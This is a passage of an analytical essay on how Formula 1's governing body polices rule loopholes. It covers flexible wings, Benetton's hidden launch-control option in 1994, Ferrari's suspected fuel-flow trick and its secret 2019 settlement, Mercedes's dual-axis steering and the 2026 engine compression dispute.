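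McLaren had won six of the eight races before the change. It finished first and second in Spain and won six of the seven races from Spain to the Netherlands. Qualifying also went against the prediction. Red Bull's Max Verstappen had been fastest in three of the first eight qualifying sessions, but in Spain he was third, more than 0.3 seconds slower than McLaren's Oscar Piastri. Piastri's pole margin was the biggest of the season so far, according to The Race's *F1's wing clampdown effects are bigger than they seem*. Noble reports in *The true impact of F1's mid-season rule change is still to come* that James Allison, the technical director of Mercedes, joked that "space aliens" watching from afar would probably not have noticed the change.

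These results are strong evidence against the idea that McLaren was winning because its front wing bent more than its rivals' wings. They are much weaker evidence of how much lap time bending gains, because every team had to comply at once, leaving no unaffected car for comparison. If the stiffer wings had slowed every team by 0.2 seconds a lap, the order would have stayed the same. Autosport's *Why flexi-wing tests were not F1's "magic bullet"* concluded that the tests had a greater effect than some claimed but a negligible effect on the order.

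Teams had also had four months to prepare, and McLaren had already tried its new wing in practice at Imola, two races earlier. Several teams brought other new parts to Spain. According to The Race's *11 things we learned from F1's Spanish GP*, Sauber attributed most of its improvement there to an upgrade that included a new floor, and its driver with the new parts was about 0.35 seconds faster in Friday practice than his teammate with the old ones. A difference of that size could easily hide the effect of a stiffer wing.

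Red Bull won six of the last nine races of the season, starting in Italy, three months after the change. Both teams had altered their cars by then, so the recovery is weak evidence of a delayed effect.

### Wings that may move, and the power to add tests

In 2026 the FIA allowed both wings to move by design. Their flaps lie flatter on the straights, in what the rules call straight-line mode, and return to a steeper corner mode before the car turns. This provides the low drag that teams had been seeking from flexible wings. Tombazis had predicted that the FIA might be able to relax some of its tests as a result, and the limits for the front wing are looser than in late 2025, though the wings have different shapes, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Teams still have a reason to want a flexible front wing, because the flaps stay in corner mode through both slow and fast corners, and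 a wing that flattened a little in the fast ones could improve the car's balance.

Engineers quickly used the new freedom to go beyond an ordinary opening flap. Ferrari and Red Bull developed rotating rear wings, which Vasseur jokingly named after the Macarena dance. After Verstappen crashed in both Austria and Britain, the FIA asked the two teams for more information and formally analysed how the device might fail. It examined how quickly the wing closed and the risk of a hydraulic failure, then decided that the designs were safe, according to *FIA clears Macarena wing after safety review* (2026). *Mercedes explain delayed introduction of popular F1 2026 innovation* (2026) reports that Mercedes brought its own version to the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix in December.

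The FIA can still add or modify load tests for any bodywork that "appears to be, or is suspected of, moving". No list of tests can cover every load on every part of a car, and this power lets the FIA change the tests without the Formula One Commission process that an ordinary rule change requires. The FIA used earlier versions of the power in 2010, 2021 and 2025. In 2025, it tightened the rear-wing test in the week between the Australian and Chinese Grands Prix.

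The drawback is that a team can build a wing to the published limit and then have to replace it. The FIA eased this problem by delaying the 2025 front-wing tests and allowing the temporary tolerance in 2021. But some uncertainty suits the FIA, because a team that does not know the next test has a reason to leave a margin.

The 2026 rules also require the tested bodywork to bend roughly in proportion to the load, up to the highest load it meets on the track. This would rule out a spring that gives way just above the test load. The rules prohibit any system that circumvents the tests, seeks to, or "is suspected of" doing so. Read literally, the last phrase would make a part illegal on suspicion alone, though stewards would presumably want evidence. The FIA can gather it by requiring a team to submit calculations or run with measuring devices on the car.

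## Suspected breaches that could not be proved: hidden software in 1994 and fuel flow in 2019

Software and fuel flow are harder to check than a bending wing, which a camera can film. In 1994 the FIA's experts found a forbidden program in the Benetton team's software but could not show that anyone had used it in a race. In 2019 rivals suspected Ferrari of burning fuel faster than the rules allowed. The FIA investigated for months, failed to prove a breach, and settled with Ferrari on secret terms.

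### Option 13

For the 1994 season the FIA banned most electronic driver aids. Article 9.5 of the FIA's *Réglement technique Formule 1 1994* (1994) says only "Traction control is forbidden." A tyre accelerates a car best when it turns slightly faster than the car is moving, typically by about ten per cent. With too much power it spins and loses grip. Traction control detects the spin and cuts the engine's power until the tyre grips again. Launch control adds an automatic clutch and gear changes, so the driver can make a fast start with a single action. In the first three seconds, a car that accelerates at an average of 10 metres per second squared covers 45 metres, about a car's length more than the 40.5 metres covered by one that averages 9.

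According to RaceFans, rivals had doubts about Michael Schumacher's starts for Benetton, and Williams had filmed them. After Schumacher won the San Marino Grand Prix on 1 May 1994, the FIA asked the teams of the first three finishers for their source code, the human-readable instructions that a compiler turns into the code a computer runs. It hired Liverpool Data Research Associates (LDRA), a firm that checked aircraft software, to examine the source code.

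Only one team complied in full. Benetton replied on 10 May that it could not release the code for commercial reasons and offered a demonstration instead. The FIA accepted, but Benetton cancelled the tests planned for 28 June because it was still discussing non-disclosure agreements with Ford, its engine partner. The demonstration took place on 6 July but left questions that LDRA could answer only by reading the code. It did so at Benetton's factory on 19 July, eleven weeks after the race. The report by Charlie Whiting, then the FIA's technical delegate, gives these dates and was published in full by the FIA (1994).

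The code contained launch control. Benetton said that it used the function only in testing and that switching it on required recompiling the code. LDRA found that an engineer could also switch it on in seconds by connecting a laptop to the gearbox computer. The laptop's menu showed only ten options, but an operator who kept scrolling could reach option 13 and enable launch control. To operate the system, the driver then had to work the gear paddles in a particular sequence, with the gearbox and the clutch and throttle pedals in set positions.

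Benetton's representatives conceded that the laptop method worked but said it surprised them. They said the elaborate procedure was meant to stop anyone from switching the system on by accident. That explains the driver's sequence fairly well, but not the invisible menu entry, since a visible option with a lock would have been just as safe. Whiting wrote that Benetton had given no satisfactory explanation for this "apparent attempt to conceal the feature".

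### Presence without proof of use

The World Motor Sport Council considered the report on 26 July. According to its ruling (FIA, 1994), the council found that all three teams' software contained a feature that could breach the rules. It let the race result stand, citing a lack of evidence that Benetton had used its device and "certain evidence" that it had not.

Article 2.6, which required teams to satisfy the officials that their cars complied, could have supported a harsher decision. According to Motor Sport's *Benetton in the dock*, Max Mosley, the FIA's president, had insisted that teams had to prove compliance and that the FIA did not have to prove a breach. Whiting wrote that he was "not satisfied" under this article, which on Mosley's reading was enough for a breach. But the FIA then took on the burden of proof itself, announcing that it would have sought Benetton's exclusion from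 the championship if the evidence had proved that the team used launch control.

The council had good reasons to hesitate. A team can hardly prove that it never used a program that was on its car. Its obvious evidence would be telemetry, the data that the car sends to the garage, but LDRA's Mike Hennell told reporters that any telemetry "could be a simulation". If the council had punished a team for merely having such code, it might also have had to exclude the other two teams, although Whiting had found one team's demonstration entirely satisfactory. But Hennell's warning also applies to any evidence that Benetton supplied in its own favour, and the council did not describe the evidence it relied on.

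The hidden option suggests that someone at Benetton wanted launch control to stay available and unnoticed. It does not show that anyone enabled it at San Marino, and LDRA, which had read the code, thought the best evidence was that nobody had. Motor Sport reported that McLaren, Ferrari and Williams also had redundant systems in their software, and that removing them took time. Benetton argued that removing the code could make the rest of the software unstable, according to Motor Sport's *Grand designs 1994*, but other teams had removed traction control without difficulty.

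The council fined Benetton and McLaren $100,000 each for failing to hand over their source code immediately, though McLaren could still ask for a hearing. At the same meeting it fined Benetton $500,000 for ignoring officials' instructions at the British Grand Prix. A team that expected its code to get it thrown out of the championship would gladly have paid $100,000 to keep the code private.

### From a ban on code to a standard computer

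The day after the ruling, Whiting sent the teams new instructions, which the FIA (1994) also published. Before the next race, each team had to declare any software feature that might infringe the rules, even a disabled one. It had to remove all such features after the Belgian Grand Prix at the end of August. If inspectors found one from the Italian Grand Prix onwards, the FIA would assume it was there to be used.

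This spared the FIA from having to prove what had happened in a car during a race, because inspectors now only had to find the forbidden code. They could demand immediate access to a team's source code, along with the compilers and program libraries needed to turn it into machine code, so that the team could not show them legal code and race with something else. Inspectors also had to be able to read out the contents of the car's computers, and each program needed a version number that matched its source code. Teams had to show that they were not loading forbidden features into memory that they could erase before an inspection. In return, the FIA promised confidentiality and said that LDRA would be the only outside firm to see the code.

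But inspectors still had to recognise traction control when they saw it. A program can detect wheelspin without measuring the wheels at all. If the engine turns G times for each turn of a driven wheel of radius r, and the car accelerates at a, then while the tyres grip, the engine's rotational speed rises at the rate

α = G a / r

With G at 10, r at 0.33 metres and a at 10 metres per second squared, the engine gains about 2,900 revolutions a minute every second. If it gains speed faster than that, the wheels are spinning. A program that cuts the ignition whenever the engine accelerates too quickly therefore works as traction control, but its programmer could call it engine protection.

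The problem troubled the FIA for seven seasons. According to Motor Sport, the FIA and the teams eventually conceded that the only way to police traction control was to make it legal again, which they did from the Spanish Grand Prix in April 2001. Every team could then use the system openly, so honest teams no longer risked losing to one that used it secretly. But legalisation meant giving up the ban's aim of leaving drivers to control wheelspin themselves.

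The FIA restored the ban in 2008, when it required every team to use the same engine computer, which McLaren's electronics company and Microsoft supplied. The teams then all ran common software under the FIA's control, so inspectors no longer had to search each team's own control program for anything suspicious.

The FIA's *2020 F1 Technical Regulations* (2019) show how this arrangement works. The power unit must produce the torque that the FIA's standard software demands, and approved sensors measure the torque at the engine's output shaft and at each driveshaft. Teams still choose many of the settings, as the arguments over engine maps for exhaust blowing had shown, so the rules restrict the settings too. With the accelerator pedal held still and the engine above 4,000 revolutions a minute, the torque demand may fall by no more than 45 newton-metres for each extra 1,000 revolutions a minute.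 A much steeper fall would act as crude traction control, because the engine speeds up when a wheel spins and the map would then cut the power.

The standard computer did more to enforce the ban than any inspection had, but it also stopped teams from competing by writing their own engine control software.

### What a fuel-flow meter can miss

Since 2014 the FIA had limited the engine's power by limiting its fuel. Fuel could flow at no more than 100 kilograms an hour, and below 10,500 revolutions a minute the limit fell with the engine's speed N:

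Q = 0.009 N + 5.5

A fuel flow of 100 kilograms an hour is about 28 grams a second. If each kilogram releases 43 megajoules and the engine turns half of that into work, it produces about 600 kilowatts, or 800 horsepower. At that efficiency, each extra one per cent of fuel adds about eight horsepower.

A meter inside the fuel tank checked the flow with ultrasound. As *How Formula 1 reacted to fuel trickery* explains, transducers at the two ends of a tube fire short bursts of sound towards each other. Sound travels faster with the flow than against it. If the tube has length L and the sound takes time t₁ downstream and t₂ upstream, the fuel's speed u is

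u = (L/2) (1/t₁ − 1/t₂)

Multiplying the fuel's speed by its density and the tube's cross-sectional area gives the mass flow. The meter took about 2,200 readings a second, and the FIA filtered them to remove noise.

In 2019 Ferrari's car sometimes gained half a second on the straights, according to *Ferrari rivals ‘surprised and shocked’ by team’s engine ‘settlement’ with FIA*. Rivals suspected that it was exceeding the fuel-flow limit between the meter's readings, using a technique called aliasing. Suppose the flow pulses 2,200 times a second around an average of 106 kilograms an hour, rising to 112 and falling to 100. If the meter takes each reading exactly when the flow is lowest, it records a steady 100 while the engine receives six per cent more fuel. By the estimate above, that is worth about 48 horsepower. One technician told RaceFans that aliasing might gain as much as 50.

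The pulses would have to stay in step with the meter. At 2,201 pulses a second, the readings would drift through the whole pulse cycle every second, and the meter would show the flow exceeding the limit. But the teams could see the meter's data, so in principle an engineer could adjust the pulses until the recorded flow was lowest. Producing such pulses in a car's fuel line would still be difficult, and no published evidence shows that Ferrari did it.

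The rule limited the fuel flow itself, not the meter's reading, so a team that sent extra fuel past the meter undetected would be in breach, whereas a wing's compliance was defined by its load tests. However, the fuel rule didn't specify an interval over which to measure the flow. A team could perhaps have argued about that, since injectors deliver fuel in bursts even in an ordinary engine.

As a second check, the FIA had already told teams in February 2019 that it would weigh randomly chosen cars before and after races and compare the fuel used with the meter's total, RaceFans reported. This would probably have caught a team that ran six per cent over the limit for a whole race, because the difference would have been several kilograms. It was of little use against short bursts, because an engine burns about 1.7 kilograms in a minute at full throttle. Six per cent of that is about 100 grams,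 which is hard to detect by weighing a car of more than 740 kilograms.

### Three directives and a second meter

A team that suspects a rival can protest, or it can ask the FIA whether it may use the suspected trick itself. *TECH TUESDAY* explains that if the FIA refuses, it tells all the teams. Red Bull asked on 22 October 2019, and its chief engineer, Paul Monaghan, described three ways to keep the meter's readings within the limit at its measuring points while more fuel flowed in between. One idea was to interfere with the meter using a pulsing electrical signal.

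Nikolas Tombazis of the FIA replied in a technical directive at the United States Grand Prix that all three would be illegal. *FIA responds to Red Bull's fuel-flow clarification request* quotes the two articles he relied on. One allowed teams to use the sensor only as the FIA specified. The other banned anything with "the purpose and/or effect" of increasing the flow rate after the measuring point. Because the ban covered effect as well as purpose, the FIA did not need to know why an engineer had built a system, which had been a major difficulty with the engine maps of 2011.

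F1i's *FIA tightens fuel flow rules with third technical directive* reported that a second directive, before the Brazilian Grand Prix, dealt with flammable liquids in an engine's cooling system. Another theory about Ferrari was that oil leaked from the cooler into the engine's intake air and burned as fuel without passing through the meter. Autosport's *F1 fuel legality push intensifies as FIA adds extra sensor for 2020* reported that the third directive required an additional fuel-flow meter for 2020.

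RaceFans noted that Ferrari's advantage on the straights appeared to shrink at the United States Grand Prix. Ferrari had started the previous six races from pole position but took none of the last three poles of the season. This fits the suspicion, but Ferrari's Sebastian Vettel still qualified second in the United States, and three circuits are a small sample. The Race's *The “robust” legality crackdown in F1’s engine saga* points out that the FIA never said the directives were about Ferrari.

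The new meter sat in the same fuel line as the old one but took its readings at random moments, so pulses of fuel could not stay in step with them. In the example above, one second's 2,200 readings would average within about 0.1 kilograms an hour of the true 106, which is close enough to expose the excess. It also encrypted its data and sent them only to the FIA, which chose each car's meter from a pool at every event. The meter could not detect fuel that an engine had stored downstream of it or oil that never passed through it, although its maker, Sentronics, advertised that the design made exceeding the limit "impossible".

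For 2026 the FIA went back to a single meter, from a different supplier, with data that both it and the teams can see. It also replaced the mass limit with an energy limit of 3,000 megajoules an hour, according to The Race's *Another F1 2026 engine loophole shut down by FIA*. In October 2025 the FIA banned "intentional heating or chilling" of the meter, which might distort the readings. By December, The Race reports, it had replaced this with a ban on any device, system or procedure whose purpose is to change the meter's temperature. The new wording covers more methods but still depends on purpose, whereas the rule Tombazis cited in 2019 also covered effect.

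### The private settlement

On 28 February 2020, minutes before pre-season testing ended, the FIA announced that it had finished analysing Ferrari's power unit and had reached a settlement with the team, the terms of which would stay private. In the statement, which *FIA reaches settlement with Ferrari following 2019 engine investigation* reproduces, the FIA did not say whether the engine had been legal, but said that it and Ferrari had agreed on technical commitments to improve the monitoring of all power units and to assist the FIA's research on emissions and sustainable fuels.

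Five days later, all seven teams that did not use Ferrari engines objected jointly to the secrecy and reserved the right to go to court. The FIA replied the next day. According to *FIA responds to teams over Ferrari settlement objection*, its investigation had raised suspicions that the power unit had not always stayed within the rules. Ferrari denied this. The FIA "was not fully satisfied" but judged that it could not provide "unequivocal evidence of a breach", and it wanted to avoid long litigation with an uncertain result.

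Jean Todt, then the FIA's president, went further in April. "We think that what Ferrari did was not legal," he said in *Todt put "a lot of pressure" on staff to get Ferrari answers*. He added that a case might have taken years and that Ferrari had received a sanction. He had encouraged the other teams to protest, but none did. They had accused him of discouraging them from protesting, which he denied.

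The FIA may have demanded more proof than it needed. Unequivocal evidence is a stricter standard than the "comfortable satisfaction" its courts now apply. As in 1994, the FIA also did not rely on the team's duty to show that its car complied. But a court could easily have asked what exactly Ferrari was supposed to have done, and the FIA evidently had no complete answer. *Todt wanted Ferrari to reveal secret agreement* (2020) reports that Todt blamed the FIA's shortage of engineers.

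Ferrari fell from second in the 2019 championship to sixth in 2020, its worst season since 1980. The Race's *Picking through the wreckage of Ferrari's 2020 F1 humiliation* estimates that the engine lost about 65 horsepower because of the directives. Mattia Binotto, who ran the team, later acknowledged that Ferrari had lost some performance in adapting to them, though he said that most manufacturers had to adapt. The car's aerodynamics were also a problem. Binotto said in July 2020 that they did not perform on the track as they had in development. The loss of power is decent evidence that Ferrari had been doing something the directives stopped, but it doesn't settle whether that was a breach or a disputed reading of the rules.

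The settlement was the only remedy in either case that dealt with what Ferrari or Benetton might already have done. Legalising traction control, standardising the computer and adding a second fuel-flow meter affected only future races. Of those three, the second meter interfered least with the competition, because manufacturers could still design their own engines and the fuel-flow limit stayed in force. It was possible because a better instrument can measure fuel flow, whereas inspectors in the 1990s could not have used a sensor to determine which of several plausible purposes a line of code served.

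### For and against secrecy

Binotto defended the secrecy at a press conference in July 2020, according to the transcript in the FIA's *F1* (2020). He said there had been no clear breach, or Ferrari would have been disqualified, and that any explanation would reveal intellectual property. The FIA could also argue that a private agreement got it technical help and a sanction, when a trial might have produced neither. Publishing the method, if there was one, might have let other teams copy it before the new meters were in place.

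Christian Horner of Red Bull objected that a car is either legal or illegal, and that private agreements about legality only promote suspicion. Toto Wolff of Mercedes was more careful, saying that the settlement might have been good governance but that people who did not know its terms could hardly judge. The FIA called the agreement "dissuasive", but secrecy weakened it as a deterrent because other teams could not tell what penalty a similar attempt would bring.

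In 1994, the FIA said it released Whiting's report to avoid speculation, but Motor Sport observed that releasing it had the opposite effect. Some people in the paddock thought the FIA was trying to tarnish a title it could not take away. Still, anyone could read about option 13, Benetton's explanations and the fine, and form an opinion.

The 1994 report also shows that protecting intellectual property, which was Binotto's concern, did not require complete secrecy. Whiting described what the experts had found, while the FIA kept the source code confidential. Todt said that he would have liked to publish the details of the Ferrari case but that Ferrari would not agree. An article in the FIA's disciplinary rules bound it to confidentiality but allowed it to publish the "outcome" of an inquiry. If an outcome includes any sanction, the FIA could have announced Ferrari's without revealing anything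 about the engine's design.

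## Dual-axis steering and asking for approval in advance

In the Benetton and Ferrari cases, the FIA investigated systems after they had raced. Mercedes consulted it about dual-axis steering (DAS) before the system first ran in public, in February 2020. DAS let the driver change the angle between the front wheels by pushing or pulling the steering wheel. Red Bull protested and lost, but by then the FIA had banned the device from 2021 onwards.

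### What the driver gained by sliding the wheel

Engineers usually point a racing car's front wheels slightly outwards, a setting called toe-out, so that the inside wheel is already turned a little into the corner when the driver begins to steer. On a straight, toe-out makes each front tyre roll at a small angle to the car's path, so its tread scrubs sideways, which heats the rubber and slows the car.

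Mechanics normally set the angle in the garage, and it stays fixed while the car is on track. Mercedes's drivers could change it on the straights by pulling the steering wheel towards them, according to Racer's *Mercedes DAS confirmed legal; Red Bull protest dismissed* (2020), and then push the wheel back for the next corner.

Suppose each front wheel points outwards by an angle δ, in radians, and each tyre produces a sideways force of C newtons per radian. The two sideways forces cancel, but both also point slightly backwards, and together they create a drag of

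D = 2 C δ²

If each front wheel has half a degree of toe-out and produces 2,500 newtons of side force per degree (plausible round numbers, not Mercedes's own), the two wheels together create about 22 newtons of drag. Overcoming that drag at 300 kilometres an hour takes 1.8 kilowatts. Eliminating it would make a 700-kilowatt car less than half a kilometre an hour faster.

Tyre temperature was therefore probably the larger benefit. Those 1.8 kilowatts become heat in the front tyres, mostly at their inner edges. With DAS, a driver could straighten the wheels when the tyres were too hot and keep the toe-out when they were too cold. Because the drag and heat grow with the square of the angle, Mercedes could also use more toe-out in the corners than a team whose drivers couldn't reduce it on the straights.

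### Steering or suspension

The pandemic delayed the 2020 season until July. Red Bull protested after the second practice session of the opening race, in Austria. It cited Article 3.8, the successor to the rule used against Renault's mass damper, and Article 10.2.3, which forbade adjusting the suspension while the car was moving.

Adrian Newey of Red Bull and James Allison of Mercedes disagreed about whether DAS was steering at all, as Autosport's *What Red Bull's Austrian GP protest tells us about Mercedes' DAS* recounts. Both sides had a good case. Toe is normally part of a car's suspension set-up, and turning the two wheels in opposite directions doesn't make the car change course. But the driver was moving the front wheels with the steering wheel. Ordinary steering also changes the toe, because the inside wheel follows a tighter circle than the outside one and designers make the two turn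 by different amounts, so changing the toe on the move can't be illegal in itself.

The stewards rejected the protest late that evening because they accepted DAS as part of the steering system, though an unconventional part. Steering always alters a car's aerodynamics and the behaviour of its suspension, so the rules have to allow those effects. The Race's *Why F1 stewards ruled in favour of Mercedes* explains that DAS received the same allowances. As with the mass damper and the inerter, the outcome depended on how the part was classified rather than on the size of its aerodynamic effect.

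The FIA had been stricter about steering before. Some teams had designed their suspension so that turning the wheels changed the car's height. Charlie Whiting accepted that some of this was normal, but for 2018 he limited it to five millimetres and made the teams prove that they complied, according to *FIA clamps down on trick F1 steering systems*. For changes of toe, the FIA rewrote the definition of permitted steering, although it could have set a similar limit.

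### A ban written before the device appeared

The ban was in the FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Technical Regulations* (2019), published on 31 October 2019, 16 weeks before the public learned of DAS, as The Drive (2020) pointed out. Under the new article, only the rotation of a single steering wheel could determine how the steered wheels were aligned, so sliding it could have no effect. The relationship also had to be a "monotonic function", meaning that each position of the steering wheel had to give exactly one angle of the front wheels, and turning it further one way could never turn them back. The inner ends of the rods that steer the wheels had to stay a fixed distance apart, which would stop a team from changing the toe with some other control.

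Motorsport Week (2020) inferred from the timing that Mercedes's disclosure had prompted the ban. *DAS will not be allowed in F1 in 2021* was less sure, since the FIA was rewriting the whole rulebook for 2021 and might have clarified the steering rules anyway. The wording favours the first explanation, because a conventional steering rack already keeps the rods a fixed distance apart, and the FIA had little reason to require this unless it knew of a design that did not.

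If Mercedes did give its idea away, it still got to use it for a season. Article 2.2 of the FIA's *2020 Formula One Technical Regulations* (2019) required every team's agreement for any change to the 2020 rules after 30 April 2019, except on safety grounds. Mercedes could therefore have vetoed any such change that banned DAS. Asking the FIA early gave it more time to close a gap in the rules, so teams had a reason to wait until the deadline had passed.

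The pandemic nearly let Mercedes use DAS for a second season, because the FIA postponed its new rules, which banned the system, until 2022 and let teams keep their 2020 cars for 2021. On 31 March 2020, a month before the deadline for the following season's rules, the FIA added the ban to the revised 2021 regulations. RaceFans suggested that the FIA wanted to spare teams the cost of developing their own versions.

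The ban also protected Mercedes from competition in 2020. Other teams could have raced a similar system, but Motorsport Week's sources thought a copy would take several months, and the ban would have made it useless by the end of the year.

### What a team must tell the FIA

Article A9.5 of the FIA's General Provisions sets out the present procedure. A team or engine manufacturer may ask in writing how the FIA interprets a rule. It must supply

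- a full description of the interpretation it intends to adopt, with drawings, schematics or calculations as appropriate;
- its opinion of the immediate and long-term implications for other rules and for the championship;
- the precise way in which it expects the interpretation to affect its performance.

The FIA may demand more information before it answers. It must reply in writing and explain its reasons fully, but the article sets no deadline. The answer is advisory, and under Article A9.7 a team can't rely on anything the FIA says orally.

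The requirement to discuss the wider implications is broader than it used to be. Under the 2020 rules, teams had to discuss later developments of the design and its effects on "other parts of the car". The FIA's 2026 technical rules repeat that older wording, so a team with a new device now has reason to answer both sets of questions. In effect, the FIA is asking the team that found a loophole to explain how much it allows, and that team has an obvious interest in understating it.

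The FIA may circulate its answer to every team or discuss it in an advisory committee, as long as it leaves out confidential information. That protects a team's drawings, but the valuable part of a loophole is often the team's interpretation of the rule. If the FIA had told every team in 2008 that a gap between two levels of the floor was not a hole, their engineers could have worked out a double diffuser.

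Asking for approval in advance remains voluntary, as it was for the teams with double diffusers. Some rules require approval of a particular item, such as the procedures for measuring an engine's compression ratio, but a team can generally race a new design without telling anyone beforehand.

### When it pays to ask

Suppose a device costs £3 million to develop and is worth £10 million to the team if it stays legal, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the FIA will reject it. A team that builds the device without asking can expect to gain 0.6 × 10 − 3, or £3 million. If it asks first and builds only after a favourable answer, its expected gain rises to 0.6 × (10 − 3), or £4.2 million, because it doesn't spend money developing a rejected design.

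This assumes that asking doesn't reduce the device's value. If the question leads to an early ban, or if the answer helps rivals copy the idea, the £10 million shrinks. Once it falls below £8 million, the team is better off not asking. Asking is therefore most attractive when a device is expensive, its legality is doubtful and rivals would need a long time to copy it, which describes DAS fairly well.

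Ross Brawn, whose team had raced the double diffuser and who by 2020 ran motorsport for the Formula One Group, wanted to make loopholes riskier to use. He said future governance would let the FIA stop a surprise design quickly if enough teams agreed. Someone with a loophole would then have to wonder, "do I want to use it and risk it being stopped?" In the example, a greater risk of a ban makes a secret design less valuable, but a team that asks first also loses if the same majority can ban an approved design.

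### Lotus's reactive suspension

An approval is also less useful if the FIA can withdraw it. When a car brakes, weight shifts forwards and the nose dips. If a 700-kilogram car has its centre of gravity 0.3 metres up and 3.3 metres between its axles, slowing at 40 metres per second squared transfers about 2,500 newtons to the front. With the stiffness from the earlier mass damper example, 250,000 newtons per metre, the nose drops by ten millimetres. To leave room for that drop, the team has to run the front wing higher than it would like for the rest of the lap.

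Lotus, the renamed Renault team, developed a mechanical system that used the twisting force from the brakes to hold the nose up. It reportedly tested the system in Abu Dhabi in November 2011. In January 2012, Autosport's *Lotus's rivals set to be forced to copy innovative reactive ride height* reported that the FIA considered the idea legal. The FIA did not class the system as a movable aerodynamic device because it was part of the suspension.

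Ferrari then proposed its own version, apparently the first rival to do so, and other teams sent in questions. On Friday 20 January, Whiting told every team that such systems were illegal. An FIA spokesman explained why in Reuters' *FIA bans reactive ride height systems* (2012). The designs shown to the FIA changed the length of a suspension member, and their primary, "if not sole", purpose appeared to be aerodynamic. The FIA thought they broke Article 3.15 and possibly two suspension rules, including the ban on adjustment while the car is moving.

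Eric Boullier, who ran Lotus, complained that the FIA had backed the team at every stage and then banned the system "with no discussion". Autosport's *Lotus expresses disappointment at FIA's decision to ban its reactive ride system* dates the first approval to January 2010. *Formula 1 teams have been told by the FIA that reactive ride*, also in Autosport, had put it at "last January", which probably means 2011. Boullier's remark that the suspension took "a couple of years" fits the earlier date better. The evidence for the approval comes from Boullier and unnamed sources, and the FIA did not publish its letters to the team. However, an FIA spokesman did not deny that the FIA had changed its mind.

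James Allison, then technical director of Lotus, was more relaxed than Boullier. He said that Whiting could give an opinion, hear other arguments and "be swung by those". This is a fair description of an advisory system. Whiting had first heard mainly from a team that wanted approval, and he reconsidered when others gave him reasons to refuse it. Lotus could have raced the system and defended it before the stewards, but Boullier said the team had to respect the rule.

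Lotus still lost development money that an early refusal would have saved. In the earlier example, suppose the FIA refuses only half of the doomed designs when a team first asks, and rejects the rest after the team has built them. The expected gain from asking falls from £4.2 million to £3.6 million, which halves its advantage over keeping quiet.

### Questions aimed at a rival

A team can also ask about a device it doesn't intend to build. Autosport's *Formula 1's latest suspension row explained* lists three uses for a request: to check a planned design, to understand a rival's, and to alert the FIA that a rival may be in a grey area. Red Bull asked about fuel flow in 2019 for the third reason, and Ferrari had used the same method in December 2016.

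In 2014 the FIA effectively banned suspension that linked the front and rear of the car hydraulically. Mercedes then found ways to get much of the same effect with separate systems at each end. Red Bull's car was rumoured to sink at the rear on the straights to reduce drag. Other teams reportedly became suspicious after a radio conversation at the 2016 Abu Dhabi Grand Prix, in which Red Bull's driver Daniel Ricciardo and his engineers discussed how suspension settings affected the aerodynamics.

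Autosport's *Ferrari letter prompts row over 2017 Formula 1 suspension designs* quotes a letter in which Simone Resta, Ferrari's chief designer, told Whiting that Ferrari was considering "a family of suspension devices". Resta asked about suspension that moved against the load on it, for example by extending when the load should have compressed it. He also asked about a means of storing energy from the wheels' movement and releasing it later to shift a spring's mounting. An ordinary spring releases its stored energy as soon as the load comes off. A device that delays the release could lower the car on a straight and raise it again for a corner.

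Oddly, Resta used the letter to argue against the idea he was supposedly proposing. He wrote that the devices did little for suspension's main job, isolating the car from bumps, and had a "much larger" effect on ride height and aerodynamics. He also cited a 2011 directive that distinguished details "wholly incidental to the main purpose of the suspension system" from those contrived to affect the aerodynamics. A team hoping for approval would have played down the aerodynamic benefit, as Renault did in 2006.

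Whiting replied that any such system "would be likely to contravene" Article 3.15, and every team received the correspondence. Unlike a protest, Ferrari's letter did not require it to name a rival, prove what was in the rival's car or wait for the first race. The answer also came while other teams were still building their 2017 cars, so they had to choose between a design that the FIA might reject and a slower one that was clearly legal.

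Talks between the teams failed to settle the matter. The FIA then warned that it could make a team remove its suspension unless the team proved that aerodynamic gain was not the main purpose, according to Autosport's *FIA warns Formula 1 teams over trick suspension designs*. Ferrari got at least one rival's design changed without a protest, though reports differ on which teams were affected. In March, Autosport's *Mercedes and Red Bull had to alter F1 suspension designs for 2017* reported that the FIA had asked Mercedes and Red Bull for changes, and that their designs were widely understood to have been Ferrari's real target. *Only Red Bull changed suspension system* (2017) relays a German newspaper's claim that the changes affected only Red Bull and Force India.

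This tactic works only if the question describes the rival's device accurately. Renault's enquiry about McLaren's inerter failed because Renault had misunderstood the drawing. Ferrari had a related problem in 2026, when it proposed a way to extend the diffuser and the FIA refused. About three months later, at the Canadian Grand Prix, the Mercedes had small serrated wedges on the diffuser's rear edge. Mercedes had attached them to permitted floor supports, under a rule that lets teams smooth sharp edges. Ferrari complained, but the FIA replied that the two designs relied on different interpretations.

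Ferrari then warned that other teams might put such spikes at the edges of the floor, where they could puncture a rival's tyres. According to The Race's *Why Mercedes has changed its F1 car after FIA/Ferrari intervention*, the FIA changed a directive after the Barcelona race and stopped the practice immediately. Mercedes had used the idea for three races. Ferrari had asked first but got nothing from its own version, although the gain at stake was small.

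### One season for new technology

Article 2.5 of the 2020 rules also said that if the FIA accepted a new technology that the regulations did not specifically cover, teams could use it only until the end of that season's championship. The Formula One Commission would then review it. If the Commission felt it added no value to Formula One, the FIA would prohibit it, and any team whose technology was prohibited this way had to publish full technical details. The FIA's *2017 F1 Technical Regulations* (2016) already contained an article with the same title.

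The arrangement resembles a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how to make something that competitors may eventually use. But this rule required publication only after a ban, so the details would have been of little use to a team that wanted to copy the device, though they might have helped the FIA and other teams recognise similar ones.

There appears to be no reported case of a team having to publish a design under Article 2.5. DAS looks like an ideal candidate, since it was new, the FIA accepted it, and it lasted one season, but the FIA had banned it for the following season before that one began, without waiting for a review at the end. Mercedes could also have argued that the regulations already covered DAS, because the stewards had classified it as steering. The FIA could avoid the publication duty whenever it banned a device through an ordinary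 rule change.

The 2026 rules keep the one-season limit but drop the duty to publish. They also give the Commission "sole discretion" to decide whether a technology adds value. If it does not, the FIA "may" prohibit it, whereas the earlier text said the FIA would.

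## The 2026 compression-ratio dispute

The 2026 rules cut the permitted compression ratio from 18:1 to 16:1, and the FIA checked the ratio on cold engines. By December 2025, rivals were alleging that the Mercedes engine passed this check but exceeded 16:1 once hot. Mercedes says it kept the FIA informed while it developed the engine. The FIA added a hot test from 1 June 2026, by which time Mercedes had won the season's first five grands prix. Nobody has published proof that the engine ever exceeded the limit.

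### What a higher ratio is worth

Each piston compresses the gas in its cylinder as it rises. The volume it moves through is the swept volume, Vₛ, and the space left above it at the top is the clearance volume, V꜀. The compression ratio r is

r = (Vₛ + V꜀) / V꜀

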